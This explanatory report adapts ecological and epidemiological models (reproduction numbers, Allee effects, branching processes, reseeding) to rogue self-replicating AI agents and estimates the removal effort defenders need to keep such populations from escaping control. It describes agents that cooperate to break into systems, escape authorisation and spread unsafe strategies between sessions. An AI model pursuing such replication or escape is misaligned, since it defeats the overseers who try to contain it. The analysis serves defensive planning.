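The exact capacity limits in these simulations depend on assumptions about how people behave and how quickly they get tested. *A mathematical model to assess the effectiveness of test-trace-isolate-and-quarantine* (Heidecke, Fuhrmann and Barbarossa, 2024) uses a different kind of model, with explicit delays, and also finds that testing and tracing become less effective when many people are infected.

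### Populations that do better in large groups

Besides overstretching the remover, a large population may benefit because its members help one another. In 1932 the American ecologists Allee and Bowen found that goldfish survived longer in water containing colloidal silver when they were in a group than when they were alone. Ecologists now call it an Allee effect when individuals survive or reproduce better as their numbers rise, at least while the population is small. Fisheries scientists call it depensation.

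A population with a strong Allee effect shrinks below a certain size even without removal. The usual example is animals that are too scarce to find mates. Liz and Hilker (2014), in *Harvesting and Dynamics in Some One-Dimensional Population Models*, examined what a constant removal effort does to such a population. In one of their examples, when people remove just under 91.1% of each generation, the population holds steady at about 15% of the carrying capacity it would have if mates were easy to find. If they remove more than 91.1%, it dies out.

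If they had no difficulty finding mates, the same animals could withstand removal of up to 98.2%, and their numbers would decline gradually to zero as removal approached that share. The Allee effect therefore makes elimination easier, but it also makes a fixed effort fail suddenly rather than gradually. If people later reduce removal while the population is above its critical size, the population can recover to a high level.

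#### Crawley and Tanaka's model of AI agents

Crawley and Tanaka ask what would happen if rogue AI agents cooperated to obtain computing power. In their model, all N agents work together on one attempt at a time. The attempt succeeds with probability p(N), and success adds an average of κ new agents for every existing one. Over the same period, a share μ of the agents is lost. Growth per head over one attempt is therefore

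κp(N) − μ.

This is a net rate, after takedowns and natural losses. The population grows if p(N) exceeds μ/κ. If agents worked separately, the chance of success would not depend on how many there are, so either every population would grow or none would. With cooperation, p(N) rises with N, so there can be a break-out size above which the population grows.

To find p(N), Crawley and Tanaka treat breaking into a system as a search through a branching tree of possible steps. They assume that each extra level of depth solves the same fraction of the cases still unsolved, but that the work needed multiplies with each level. They also assume that agents can share out the branches, so that twice as many agents do twice as much useful work. Together these assumptions give

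p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₁₆) × (N/16)^(−β),

where p₁₆ is the success rate of a group of 16 and β measures how much cooperation helps. Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the break-out size:

16 × [(1 − p₁₆)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

In their example, 16 agents succeed 10% of the time, μ/κ is 0.20 and β is 0.035. The break-out size is then 16 × (0.9/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 463. A laboratory test of 16 agents would show a population that could not sustain itself, though 500 of the same agents could.

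Cooperation helps only slightly in this example. Doubling the number of agents reduces the chance of failure by 2.4%, and even 10,000 agents succeed only 28% of the time. Because success rises so slowly with the number of agents, a modest improvement in the agents themselves greatly lowers the break-out size. If a better model raises the success rate of 16 agents from 10% to 15%, the break-out size falls to 16 × (0.85/0.8)^(1/0.035), or about 90.

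The next table shows how much defenders would have to increase losses to bring the break-out size back to 463. It assumes κ is 1, so a successful attempt doubles the population before losses.

| Success rate of 16 agents | Break-out size with 20% losses | Loss rate that restores 463 | Increase in losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 463 | 20.0% | none |
| 12% | 244 | 21.8% | 9% |
| 15% | 90 | 24.4% | 22% |
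| 18% | 32 | 27.1% | 36% |
| 20% | 16 | 28.9% | 44% |

A 50% improvement in the agents' success rate thus requires only a 22% higher loss rate. Takedowns would have to rise by more than 22% if some losses happen without them. For example, if 5 of the original 20 percentage points are natural losses, defenders have to raise takedowns from 15 points to 19.4, an increase of about 30%.

#### How far to trust the number

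The figure of 463 is an illustration, because Crawley and Tanaka did not calibrate the model to any real population. It also depends on their assumptions that the mix of agents stays the same as the population grows and that the share lost does not depend on the population's size. These assumptions could be wrong in either direction. The second amounts to fixed effort, so the model leaves out the overstretched investigators described above.

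Adding them makes the outlook worse. Suppose all losses come from takedowns, and the removal rate per attempt is 20% when agents are rare but falls to 10% at 1,000 agents. With κ at 1 and the original success rate, the break-out size drops from 463 to about 170. But a larger population might be easier to notice. The share lost would then rise with population size, and the break-out size would be higher.

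The model also assumes that computing power, stolen credentials and other resources never run short. A population that passes the break-out size therefore grows without limit in the model, whereas a real population's growth would eventually slow. This assumption has little effect on the break-out size if that size is far below the carrying capacity.

Cooperation could be less efficient than the main model assumes. In one of Crawley and Tanaka's variants, useful work rises more slowly than the number of agents, and the break-out size is 1,714. In another, a shared bottleneck makes useful work level off, and the break-out size is about 550, but no population would grow if the benefit from cooperation were slightly weaker. In a third, agents get in one another's way once there are too many of them, and populations grow only between about 761 and 2,610 agents, while larger ones shrink.

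The available data don't show which version is right. Crawley and Tanaka compared their formula with OpenAI's published results for groups of 1, 4 and 16 agents on two benchmarks. In one, agents write working exploits for known software flaws. The estimates of β on that benchmark ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With those two values, the break-out sizes in the example are about 1,780 and 88. Each estimate is based on only three group sizes, and neither benchmark tests whether agents can add new members to a population. OpenAI has already run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

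## Calculating the control reproduction number

The thresholds so far compare the growth rate with the removal rate. Epidemiologists usually count successors instead. The basic reproduction number, R0, is the average number of successors one individual leaves when the population is small and uncontrolled. The control reproduction number, Rc, is the same average with control measures in place. The population grows when Rc is above 1 and shrinks when it is below 1.

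Modellers can often write down a formula for R0 even when they have none for the growth rate, as Diekmann, Heesterbeek and Roberts (2010) point out in *The construction of next-generation matrices for compartmental epidemic models*. Counting successors also makes it easier to work out the effect of a measure that reaches only some individuals, or reaches them late.

### From rates to successors

Suppose each agent starts new agents at a rate b, natural losses run at a rate d, and defenders remove agents at a rate c, which is the qE of earlier sections. The growth rate r is b − d. An agent lasts 1/(d + c) on average, so the number of successors it leaves is

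Rc = b/(d + c).

Without removal, this becomes R0 = b/d. Rc is above 1 when b is larger than d + c, that is, when r is larger than c. So Rc reaches 1 exactly where fixed effort stops working. Diekmann and colleagues proved more generally that R0 is above 1 exactly when the growth rate is above zero, even for infections that pass through several stages or affect several kinds of host.

When b = 0.6, d = 0.1 and c = 0.7 a month, an agent lasts 1.25 months on average and leaves 0.75 successors. The population shrinks by 20% a month. If the defenders stopped work, an agent would last ten months on average and leave six successors.

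Now suppose a better model raises b by half, to 0.9. Rc also rises by half, to 1.125, and the population grows by 10% a month. To bring Rc back to 0.75, total losses have to rise from 0.8 to 1.2. Natural losses are still 0.1, so the defenders have to raise c from 0.7 to 1.1, an increase of 57%. To stop the growth, they only have to raise c to 0.8, an increase of 14%.

The safety margin, c/r, was 1.4 before the better model arrived. It falls to 1 when Rc rises to 1, but the two are inverses only if natural losses are zero. In this example, restoring Rc to 0.75 leaves a safety margin of 1.375, slightly below the original 1.4.

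Rc also doesn't measure how fast a population grows or shrinks. A population with all three rates a tenth as large would have the same Rc of 0.75 but would shrink by only 2% a month. *Factors that make an infectious disease outbreak controllable* (Fraser, Riley and colleagues, 2004) gives a rough rule for growing outbreaks, in which the doubling time is about 0.69 × T/(R0 − 1). T is the generation time, the average time between one person's infection and the infections they cause. With an R0 of 2, cases double in about two days if T is three days, but in about eight months if T is a year. *Infectious disease outbreak controllability* (Thompson, Bansal and colleagues, 2026) notes that fast infections such as influenza therefore need different measures from slow ones such as HIV, even when their reproduction numbers are similar.

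Defenders have some choice in what to count as a successor. *The Failure of R0* (2011) shows that adding the same amount to births and losses changes the reproduction number but not the threshold. Say agents crash and restart on the same machine at a rate of 0.5 a month. If defenders record each restart as one loss and one birth, Rc rises from 0.6/0.8, or 0.75, to 1.1/1.3, or 0.85, although the population is shrinking as fast as before. Two teams that report different values of Rc may therefore just have different rules for counting restarts.

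### Measures that stop a share of individuals

Some measures act before an individual leaves any successors. A vaccine can prevent an infection altogether, and an AI provider might block an account before an agent can use it. If such a measure stops a share f of individuals and leaves the others alone, then

Rc = (1 − f)R0.

Van den Driessche (2017) explains in *Reproduction numbers of infectious disease models* that, with a perfect vaccine, the disease cannot spread once the vaccinated share exceeds 1 − 1/R0.

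| R0 | Share to stop for Rc = 1 | Share missed | Share to stop for Rc = 0.75 | Rc if defenders stop 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 62.5% | 0.4 |
| 4 | 75% | 25% | 81% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 90% | 10% | 92.5% | 2.0 |

A removal rate has no upper limit in principle, since defenders can always try to find agents sooner, but coverage cannot pass 100%. Each time R0 doubles, the share of agents missed has to halve. Raising coverage from 75% to 90% cuts that share from 25% to 10%, which is less than half of what it was.

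Van den Driessche's table of published estimates gives an R0 of 4.5 for smallpox in the Indian subcontinent around 1970 and 14.5 for measles in Ghana in the 1960s. A perfect vaccine would therefore have had to reach 78% of people for smallpox and 93% for measles, according to the coverage rule. The estimates for the 1918 influenza in Geneva are 1.5 for the spring wave and 3.8 for the autumn wave, so the required coverage would have risen from 33% to 74% within a year.

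The effort needed to halve the missed share depends on why individuals get through. If defenders can add independent checks that each stop half of the agents, three checks miss 12.5%, and each doubling of R0 requires just one more check. But checks often miss the same cases. If 5% of agents run on machines that no defender can inspect, the missed share can't fall below 5%, and coverage alone can't suppress a population with an R0 above 20.

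### Spread before detection

Health services often can't act until someone looks ill. Fraser and colleagues worked out how much this matters for two simple measures: isolating people who have symptoms, and tracing and quarantining their contacts. They wrote θ for the share of infections that come from people without symptoms, either because the symptoms haven't started or because they never will. If isolation prevents a share ε of the infections that people would otherwise cause after symptoms begin, then

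Rc = R0(1 − ε + εθ).

Even if isolation is immediate and perfect (ε = 1), Rc is R0 × θ. Isolation can therefore succeed only if the average infected person infects fewer than one other person before showing symptoms.

The next table uses Fraser and colleagues' estimates for four infections. Its last column multiplies the upper ends of the two ranges to give the worst case under perfect isolation.

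| Infection | R0 | Spread without symptoms (θ) | Worst-case Rc |
|---|---|---|---|
| SARS | 2–4 | below 11% | 0.44 |
| Smallpox | 4–10 | 0–20% | 2 |
| Pandemic influenza | up to 21 | 30–50% | 10.5 |
| HIV | up to about 5 | 80–100% | 5 |

Isolation was enough to control SARS but would have done little against the early spread of HIV, even though the two have similar values of R0. Fraser and colleagues concluded that smallpox needs contact tracing as well as isolation, and that influenza would be very hard to control even if both measures were 90% effective.

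Isolating people with symptoms is not enough to control COVID-19. In the model in *The implications of silent transmission for the control of COVID-19 outbreaks*, 48% of spread came from people who had not yet developed symptoms and another 3.4% from people who never did. Isolating every symptomatic case immediately still left more than a quarter of the population infected. With θ at 51%, Fraser and colleagues' formula implies that even perfect isolation of symptomatic cases fails if R0 is above about 1.95.

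Delay has the same effect as silent spread. If people wait two days between falling ill and going into isolation, the infections they cause in those days belong in θ. Contact tracing can prevent some of these infections, because it reaches people before they have symptoms. In Fraser and colleagues' simulations, it cut transmission by up to a further factor of four, but only when isolation was more than 90% effective. Tracing starts from the cases that a health service has found, so a service that misses many cases also misses their contacts. The simpler version of their model left out this link and overestimated how well tracing works, sometimes substantially.

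θ also depends on how well a disease is being controlled. *Time from Symptom Onset to Hospitalisation of Coronavirus Disease 2019 (COVID-19) Cases* explains that the share of spread from people with few symptoms should rise whenever control of visible cases improves. Suppose the average person infects 1.2 others before symptoms and 1.8 afterwards, so R0 is 3 and θ is 40%. If isolation cuts the 1.8 to 0.6, θ rises to 67% although the virus is the same. Combining the new θ with the old R0 would wrongly give an Rc of 2 under perfect isolation. Using a θ and a reproduction number from the same date gives the correct value, which is still 1.2.

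For rogue AI agents, the equivalent of the period before symptoms is the time an agent runs before defenders could notice it. An agent that starts 0.6 others a month leaves one successor in about 50 days, ignoring natural losses. If defenders need longer than that to detect it, they cannot suppress the population, however thoroughly they remove the agents they find. At 0.9 a month they have 33 days, and for a population that doubles every week they have about ten. The time available for detection is inversely proportional to the reproduction rate, and hiring more people to do takedowns doesn't lengthen it.

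### Several types at once

A single average number of successors is not enough when a population has two types that may leave different numbers of successors and may give rise to each other. Malaria, for example, passes between people and mosquitoes, and rogue agents might run both on stolen accounts with AI providers and on hijacked computers. Epidemiologists put the average for each pairing of parent and successor type in a table called the next-generation matrix. In Diekmann and colleagues' convention, columns are parent types and rows are successor types.

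| | From an agent on a stolen account | From an agent on a hijacked computer |
|---|---|---|
| New agents on stolen accounts | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New agents on hijacked computers | 0.2 | 0.9 |

These figures are invented. If there are 100 agents of each type, the next generation has 110 on accounts (60 from agents on accounts and 50 from agents on computers) and 110 on computers (20 and 90 respectively), so the whole population grows by 10% per generation. An AI provider that looked only at how accounts lead to more accounts would miss this growth because it would find 0.6, which is below 1. So would a security agency that looked only at hijacked computers, where the figure is 0.9.

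That factor, 1.1, is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, and it serves as the reproduction number for the whole population. For a two-by-two matrix, Diekmann and colleagues give the formula

½ × [trace + √(trace² − 4 × determinant)].

The trace is the sum of the diagonal entries, 0.6 + 0.9 = 1.5. The determinant is 0.6 × 0.9 − 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.44. The square root is therefore 0.7, and the result is 1.1.

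Cadotte (2026), in *Evolutionary AI Control*, gives a similar example for AI agents. Every parent leaves on average 0.75 successors of its own type and 0.5 of the other, so the whole population grows by a factor of 1.25 per generation. Cadotte also considers two lineages that never produce each other but reproduce faster when the other is common, for example because one supplies credentials and the other computing power. Either lineage alone shrinks by a quarter per generation. If both start at 1 unit, their combined size grows from 2 to about 128 in 15 generations, but if both start at a quarter of a unit or less, both die out. A matrix with fixed entries would not reveal this Allee effect between lineages.

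Often one organisation can act against only one type. Van den Driessche describes the type reproduction number, which handles this case by counting every route by which one type leads back to itself, including routes through the other type. For agents on stolen accounts it is

0.6 + (0.5 × 0.2)/(1 − 0.9) = 1.6.

The second term covers chains that pass through hijacked computers. The provider can suppress the whole population by preventing 1 − 1/1.6, or 37.5%, of new agents on accounts. The corresponding number for hijacked computers is 1.15, so the agency could suppress the population alone by preventing 13% of new agents on those computers. If the two kinds of prevention cost about the same, effort is better spent on the computers in this example.

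The provider's task is also more sensitive than the agency's to improvements in the model. If a better model raises all four entries by 10%, the provider has to prevent 92% of new agents on accounts instead of 37.5%, while the agency's share rises only from 13% to 26%. If the entries rise by a little over 11%, agents on hijacked computers sustain themselves, and nothing the provider does to accounts can suppress the population.

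### How luck affects small populations

An average of 1.1 successors doesn't guarantee growth when there are only a few agents, because all of them may happen to leave none. A branching process models this by assuming that each individual independently leaves a random number of successors, which lets us calculate the probability that the whole line dies out. Extinction is certain in the long run if the average is 1 or less, except in the trivial case where every individual leaves exactly one, but the line might survive if the average is above 1.

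*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) applied this to an agent that can ask to start copies of itself. Each agent makes a fixed number of requests, and the surrounding software approves each with the same probability. With eight requests per agent, the average number of copies each agent starts is above 1 as soon as the software approves more than an eighth of them. This is the coverage rule with an R0 of 8, so suppression requires refusing 87.5% of requests, and refusing 85% is not enough.

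Takashita then simulated populations that began with one agent, and counted a population as escaped if it reached 100,000. With an average of 0.9 successors per agent, none escaped. With 1.1, between 21% and 33% escaped, depending on how many requests each agent made. With 3, nearly all escaped, and those that did took a median of 11 generations.

A cap on total agent runs contained the population even above the threshold. When agents averaged 2 successors, about 90% of populations escaped without a cap, and none did with a cap of 4,096. This result is true almost by definition, since a population can't reach 100,000 agents in 4,096 runs. The cap is still useful to a company whose own agents start other agents, because it works even if the company misjudges the average number of successors. Rogue agents would not be subject to the cap or the approvals.

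The chance of escape depends on how evenly agents reproduce. Suppose one agent in ten leaves 11 successors and the others leave none. The average is again 1.1, but only about 2% of introductions escape. More often than not, thirty separate releases would all die out, and defenders could easily conclude that their controls were working. Thompson and colleagues likewise distinguish disease outbreaks that fade out by chance from those that people have brought under control.

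Many diseases spread unevenly, and AI systems may too. In the simulation in *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026), a few agents did most of the spreading, and the reproduction number fell below 1 as uninfected agents ran out. However, that number describes infection between existing agents rather than self-copying.

This kind of luck soon stops mattering as the number of agents rises. At an average of 1.1, a single agent with two requests has a 33% chance of founding a lasting population, while ten such agents have a 98% chance.

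### Reseeding

Reseeding can keep a population going even when Rc is below 1. With a arrivals a month from outside, and a population too small for crowding to matter, its size changes at the rate

dN/dt = a − (c − r)N.

It settles where arrivals balance the net decline:

N = a/(c − r).

The table keeps removal at 70% a month and natural losses at 10%, and assumes 20 arrivals a month.

| Growth rate (r) per month | Rc | Agents per arrival, including the arrival | Size at which the population settles |
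|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | 4 | 100 |
| 60% | 0.875 | 8 | 200 |
| 65% | 0.94 | 16 | 400 |
| 68% | 0.975 | 40 | 1,000 |
| 69% | 0.99 | 80 | 2,000 |

Every lineage in the table dies out eventually. The population persists because new lineages keep starting, and each one lasts longer as the growth rate approaches the removal rate. The third column gives the average total size of a lineage, 1/(1 − Rc).

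Defenders can shrink such a population by reducing arrivals or by widening the gap between removal and growth. Halving arrivals or doubling the gap halves the population. Doubling the gap takes 29% more removal at a growth rate of 50%, but only 7% more at 65%. Extra removal therefore shrinks the population most when removal is close to the threshold, provided the team has the capacity to keep removing the same share.

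A steady population of 100 may be good enough. Thompson and colleagues cite Britain's strategy against mpox in 2022–2023, which aimed only for a reproduction number below 1 because the government judged it could not eliminate the disease locally in that time.

#### When the source itself is growing

Arrivals may not stay constant. Cadotte studies a growing population of authorised agents in which a small share of successors escape authorisation. Escaped agents each leave fewer than one successor on average, so every escaped lineage dies out. Even so, the total number of escaped agents eventually grows at the same rate as the authorised population.

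For example, suppose there are a million authorised agents, their number grows by 10% per generation, and one escaped agent appears each generation for every 10,000 of them. If each escaped agent leaves 0.75 successors, the escaped population approaches 286 per million authorised agents, and then also grows by 10% per generation. If defenders improved until escaped agents left no successors, the ratio would fall from 286 to 91 per million, but the escaped population would be back at its old size after 12 generations. To hold it steady for longer, the share that escapes has to fall as fast as the authorised population grows.

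This matters for AI because companies plan to run many more agents, whether or not those agents become more capable. Fast takedowns provide a limited delay in this case, while better prevention at the source can keep up with the growing number of agents.

Cadotte also separates the number of agents at any moment from the running total over time. If arrivals fall as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the escaped population shrinks towards zero, but the sum of its sizes over all generations grows without limit. The sum may be the better measure of the harm that agents do while they run.

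### Applying reproduction numbers to AI agents

Most of the examples above treat a birth as the start of a new agent. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) considers another route, in which a running agent picks up an unsafe strategy from material that another agent passed on. The paper counts agent sessions rather than agents because the same model can behave safely in one session and unsafely in another, and because an unsafe session can return to normal or an operator can reset it.

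If all sessions are alike, the paper calculates R0 by multiplying the number of other sessions that an affected session passes material to, before it recovers or somebody stops it, by the probability that a recipient adopts the strategy. If there are different kinds of model, it uses a next-generation matrix. For example, if an affected session reaches four others and each adopts the strategy with probability 0.2, R0 is 0.8, and one initial failure leads to an average of five affected sessions, including the first. If the probability rises to 0.24, R0 is 0.96 and the average rises to 25 sessions. At a probability of 0.25, R0 reaches the threshold of 1.

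In this model, the first failure counts as an arrival. Wu and colleagues point out that even rare failures become likely given enough opportunities. If an agent has an independent one-in-a-million chance of going wrong on each decision, it has a 63% chance of failing at least once in a million decisions. Making failures rarer reduces arrivals but doesn't change R0. To lower R0, operators have to reduce contact between sessions, make recipients less likely to adopt what they receive, or stop affected sessions sooner.

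The formulas are easy to apply to AI agents, but most of the numbers they need are missing. Wu and colleagues did not measure how often affected sessions contact others or how quickly they recover, so they have no estimate of R0. They tested whether agents carry out harmful actions after receiving an artificial unsafe history, which covers part of the adoption probability. They say measuring the rest would require experiments on whole groups of agents, with records of which agent passed what to which. Takashita chose the approval rates, and Cadotte chose the reproduction and escape rates, to show how their models behave.

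None of these papers measures the birth rate, the natural loss rate, the rate at which defenders find agents, or the number of new arrivals for self-replicating agents. The tests by Air, Volkov and colleagues come closest, but a success rate against deliberately easy targets is only one part of a birth rate. Calculating b would also require knowing how often an agent outside a laboratory finds a target and tries.

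## Calculating how fast effort must grow when the growth rate keeps rising

In the calculations so far, the growth rate either stays constant or jumps once. If AI models keep improving, the growth rate of a rogue AI population could instead rise year after year.

### Time to failure

Suppose the growth rate r rises by a constant percentage each year, and write g for the continuous rate at which it rises. If r is the population's speed, g is its acceleration. A growth rate that doubles every year has a g of 0.69, or 69% a year. The removal rate may also rise, at a rate h. If the safety margin starts at m, then after t years it is

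m × e^(−(g − h)t).

Suppression fails when this falls to 1, which happens after

t = ln(m)/(g − h).

If a population grows at 10% a month and defenders remove it at 40% a month, the removal rate is four times the growth rate, a margin of 4. If the growth rate doubles every year and the removal rate stays constant, the defence lasts ln(4)/0.69 years, or 24 months, because the growth rate has to double twice to reach 40%. If the removal rate also rises by 12% a year, the defence lasts about 29 months.

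| Rise in removal rate (h) per year | Time to failure, margin of 4 | Time to failure, margin of 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 24 months | 36 months |
| 12% | 29 months | 44 months |
| 35% | 48 months | 73 months |
| 60% | 15 years | 22 years |
| 69% or more | Never | Never |

A larger starting margin adds little time, because only its logarithm matters. With constant removal, each doubling of the margin adds one year, so even a margin of 1,000 is gone in ten years. When the growth rate keeps rising at g, suppression holds indefinitely only if h is at least g.

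Better technology can raise a fishing fleet's removal rate without any extra effort. *A database of mapped global fishing activity 1950–2017* estimates that it made a given amount of fishing 3.5% more effective each year on average, with 1.4% for industrial fleets and 5% for small-scale ones. *A coupled human-Earth model perspective on long-term trends* uses 2%, 5% and 8%, a range that reflects estimates from individual fisheries. The growth rate of fish, r, hardly changes, so a fleet that starts at the maximum sustainable yield, where the removal rate is half of r, would reach the extinction threshold in about 20 years at 3.5% a year, without adding boats. But if the growth rate doubles every year, a removal rate that starts at four times the growth rate (a margin of 4) stays ahead for only 27 months with improvements of 8% a year, compared with 24 months without them.

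### The delay before failure shows

When the safety margin reaches 1, nothing visible happens. The population has been shrinking for a long time and is near its smallest size. To find out when the failure shows, we have to add up the net growth rate over time. With removal constant at c, and a population too small for crowding to matter,

N(t) = N₀ × exp[(r₀/g)(e^(gt) − 1) − ct].

The first term in the square brackets is all the growth since the start, and the second is all the removal. The table starts with 10,000 agents, a growth rate of 0.1 a month that doubles every year, and constant removal at 0.4 a month. (In months, g is 0.058.)

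| Month | Growth rate per month | Population |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 10,000 |
| 12 | 0.20 | 465 |
| 24 | 0.40 | 122 |
| 30 | 0.57 | 195 |
| 36 | 0.80 | 1,020 |
| 40 | 1.01 | 7,550 |
| 42 | 1.13 | 28,700 |

Suppression fails at month 24, but the population does not return to its initial size until between months 40 and 41. At month 30 it is still 98% below its initial size, so a manager who compared the two sizes would probably call the programme a success.

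The population returns to its starting size when the average growth rate since the start equals the removal rate. At month 24 the current growth rate is 0.4, but the average so far is only 0.22, so the population still has a lot of past decline to make up. Mathematicians call this balance between earlier decline and later growth an entry-exit relation. *A geometric analysis of the SIR, SIRS and SIRWS epidemiological models* (2020) explains that the push away from zero has to build up until it cancels the pull towards zero that built up earlier. Della Marca, Grifò and colleagues (2026) used the same relation in *Traveling fronts in a spatial epidemic model with slow loss of immunity* for a disease to which people gradually lose their immunity. The number of people who can catch it rises slowly during a long quiet phase, and then a rapid outbreak follows.

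When a programme starts with a larger margin, its failure takes longer to show. If the growth rate in the example begins at 0.05, the margin is 8 and suppression fails at month 36. The population then takes another 21 months to return to its original size, compared with 16 months when the margin was 4.

### How chance and new arrivals change the delay

The formula allows a population to fall to a hundredth of an agent and then recover, which no real population can do. *Niche construction as an emerging phenomenon* (2026) proves that, for very large populations, the logarithm of the population follows the running total of births minus deaths, and the population dies out if that logarithm reaches zero. In the example, the population falls by a factor of 82 before it recovers, so by this rule a population of 10,000 agents would survive the decline but one of 50 would die out.

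Near the boundary, whether the population survives depends on chance. *Winter is coming* (Carmona and Gandon, 2020) gives a formula for the chance that a single infection starts a lasting epidemic when birth and death rates change over time. In the example, assuming no natural losses, the formula gives each agent present at the start a 0.18% chance of leaving a line of descendants that survives. A population of 10,000 agents is therefore almost certain to survive, while one of 1,000 has a 16% chance of dying out and one of 100 has an 83% chance. Driving a population down while its growth rate is still low is therefore worthwhile, even if the effort can't be sustained.

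The same formula shows that a new arrival's chance of survival depends on later conditions as well as those on the day it arrives. Carmona and Gandon found that a seasonal disease introduced shortly before the low season is likely to die out even if it is spreading well at the time. A rising growth rate has the opposite effect, making survival more likely than conditions on arrival suggest. An agent released at month 12, when the removal rate is twice the growth rate, has a 4% chance of founding a lasting line. At month 24, exactly at the threshold, the chance is 25%. If the growth rate stayed at its level on release, both lines would be certain to die out.

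The main effect of reseeding is to remove the chance that the population dies out. With 20 arrivals a month, the average population returns to its initial size at about month 38 instead of month 40. If there are no agents at the start, arrivals alone bring the average population to 10,000 by month 39. Cutting arrivals to one a month delays this only to month 43, because by then the population is growing so quickly that it makes up a twentyfold difference in little more than four months.

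When infections rarely arrive from outside, the delay before an outbreak is mainly a wait for one that takes hold. Dibble, O'Dea and colleagues (2016), in *Waiting time to infectious disease emergence*, worked out how long a disease takes to cause a major outbreak once it is able to. The wait depends on how often infections arrive and how fast the reproduction number rises. If the reproduction number rises by 0.7 a year, their formula gives a median wait of about eight months when one infection arrives every two months, and about 23 months when one arrives each year. For a given disease, outbreaks that start later tend to be larger, so a longer wait is no safer.

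Chance can also make numbers rise before suppression fails. *Early-warning signals for infectious diseases with a social-media compartment* (Olajide, Lutscher and Smith?, 2026) simulated a disease whose transmission rate rose steadily through the threshold. With random disturbances from outside, reported cases always shifted upwards after the threshold, as theory predicts. When the randomness came from individual infections and recoveries, 70% of the simulated series shifted before it, perhaps because early infections happened to multiply. A visible rise in numbers is therefore poor evidence of when suppression failed, since it can come before or after the failure.

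### From removal to spending

The rule that h must be at least g is about the removal rate. A defender who has to write a budget wants to know about effort, and the two can grow at very different speeds, because better AI changes what a unit of effort achieves. Suppose that

- the growth rate is proportional to capability to the power a,
- effectiveness is proportional to capability to the power b, and
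- for a given effectiveness, removal is proportional to effort to the power s.

(These exponents have nothing to do with the arrivals a and births b of the previous section.) If capability grows at a rate k, the population's growth rate rises at ak. The removal rate rises at bk from better AI, plus s times the growth of effort. The safety margin stays constant when the two are equal, so

required growth of effort = k × (a − b)/s.

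The exponent a measures how strongly better models speed up reproduction. Doubling capability doubles the growth rate if a is 1 and quadruples it if a is 2. The exponent can be well above 1. For example, if an agent has to complete three steps to start another agent, and its chance of completing each step is proportional to its capability, then a is about 3 while success is rare. As success becomes nearly certain, a falls towards zero.

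Natural losses also raise *a* when growth is slow. If births are 0.15 a month and natural losses are 0.05, a 10% increase in births raises the growth rate by 15%. If births are 0.60, the same percentage increase raises it by only 11%. Estimating *a* from a population that could barely sustain itself would therefore overstate how much growth will speed up.

The exponent b measures how much improvements in AI help defenders find and remove agents, after allowing for the agents getting better at hiding. It could be negative if hiding improves faster than searching. Defenders can also use AI to fix the weaknesses through which agents spread, but this slows reproduction, so it lowers a instead of raising b.

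The exponent s describes how the removal rate scales with effort. If s is 1, twice the staff remove agents at twice the rate. If s is 0.5, doubling the removal rate takes four times the staff, perhaps because new searchers search places already searched, or because the remaining agents are on machines that are harder to inspect.

The table shows how much effort defenders would need, as a multiple of today's, if capability doubled every year.

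| a | b | s | Effort after one year | Effort after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.4 | 5.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 32 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 4 | 1,024 |

Small errors in the exponents change the result greatly. Across the values in the table, none of which is outlandish, effort after five years ranges from a fifth of today's level to about a thousand times today's level.

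Spending can grow more slowly than effort if what defenders buy gets cheaper. For example, if they mostly buy computing power, and its price falls at a continuous rate of 30% a year, they can double their effort every year while increasing spending by only 48% a year.

If the budget can't grow as fast as the formula requires, the first formula gives the time left. Suppose a is 2, b and s are 1, capability doubles every year and the margin is 4. A constant budget is then enough for 24 months, and one that grows by 50% a year is enough for 58. If s is 0.5 instead, the growing budget is enough for only 34 months.

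#### If defenders gain as much as the agents do

When a equals b, constant effort keeps the safety margin where it is, so the required growth is zero. If the margin is above 1, the population shrinks faster over time. For example, if growth rises from 0.1 to 0.2 a month and removal from 0.4 to 0.8, the net decline goes from 0.3 to 0.6. But if the margin is already below 1, it stays there, and the population grows faster and faster.

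Defenders also lose margin if equal gains reach them later than they reach the agents. Suppose a and b are both 1, capability doubles every year, and defenders start using each new model six months after the agents do. This divides the defenders' margin by about 1.4, so a margin of 4 becomes about 2.8. A constant delay like this reduces the margin once, by a fixed proportion, whereas a gap between a and b reduces it further every year.

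Access to the same models doesn't make a and b equal. Many of the same AI capabilities serve both cyberattack and defence, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as uncertain which side benefits more. In the simple models of Garfinkel and Dafoe's *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), extra investment by both sides favours attack when investment is low and defence when it is high. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains why this pattern would hold for cyberattacks. An attacker can use any flaw the defender has missed, but a fixed system has a finite number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough eventually fixes them all.

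If that carries over to self-replicating agents, a − b would be positive at first and negative later, and the hard part would be surviving the years before it turned negative. But real systems change, and new software brings new flaws. *The Adversarial Discount* (2026) describes another reason for doubt. Attackers gain both by improving their attacks and by degrading existing defences, and the second gain grows with the amount of defensive AI there is to degrade. A defender's early advantage can therefore shrink as it invests more.

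### When growth has a ceiling

Everything above assumes that the growth rate can keep rising. If it has a maximum, a fixed effort that removes agents faster than that maximum rate will hold the population down permanently.

Suppose the growth rate starts at 0.1 a month and doubles every year, but can't exceed 0.6. Defenders who remove agents at 0.4 a month still fail at month 24. If they raise removal once, by 88% to 0.75, the safety margin never falls below 1.25, however good the models become.

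Copying speed may limit the growth rate. If an agent needs at least ten days to obtain a machine, move the model weights and start a successor, and can start only one at a time, it can't have more than about three successors a month. Defenders then have to remove agents at more than 300% a month, so the average agent must run for less than ten days. This is demanding, and it gets harder if networks become faster or capable models become smaller, but not as the agents get cleverer. The limit doesn't apply to an agent that can start several successors at once.

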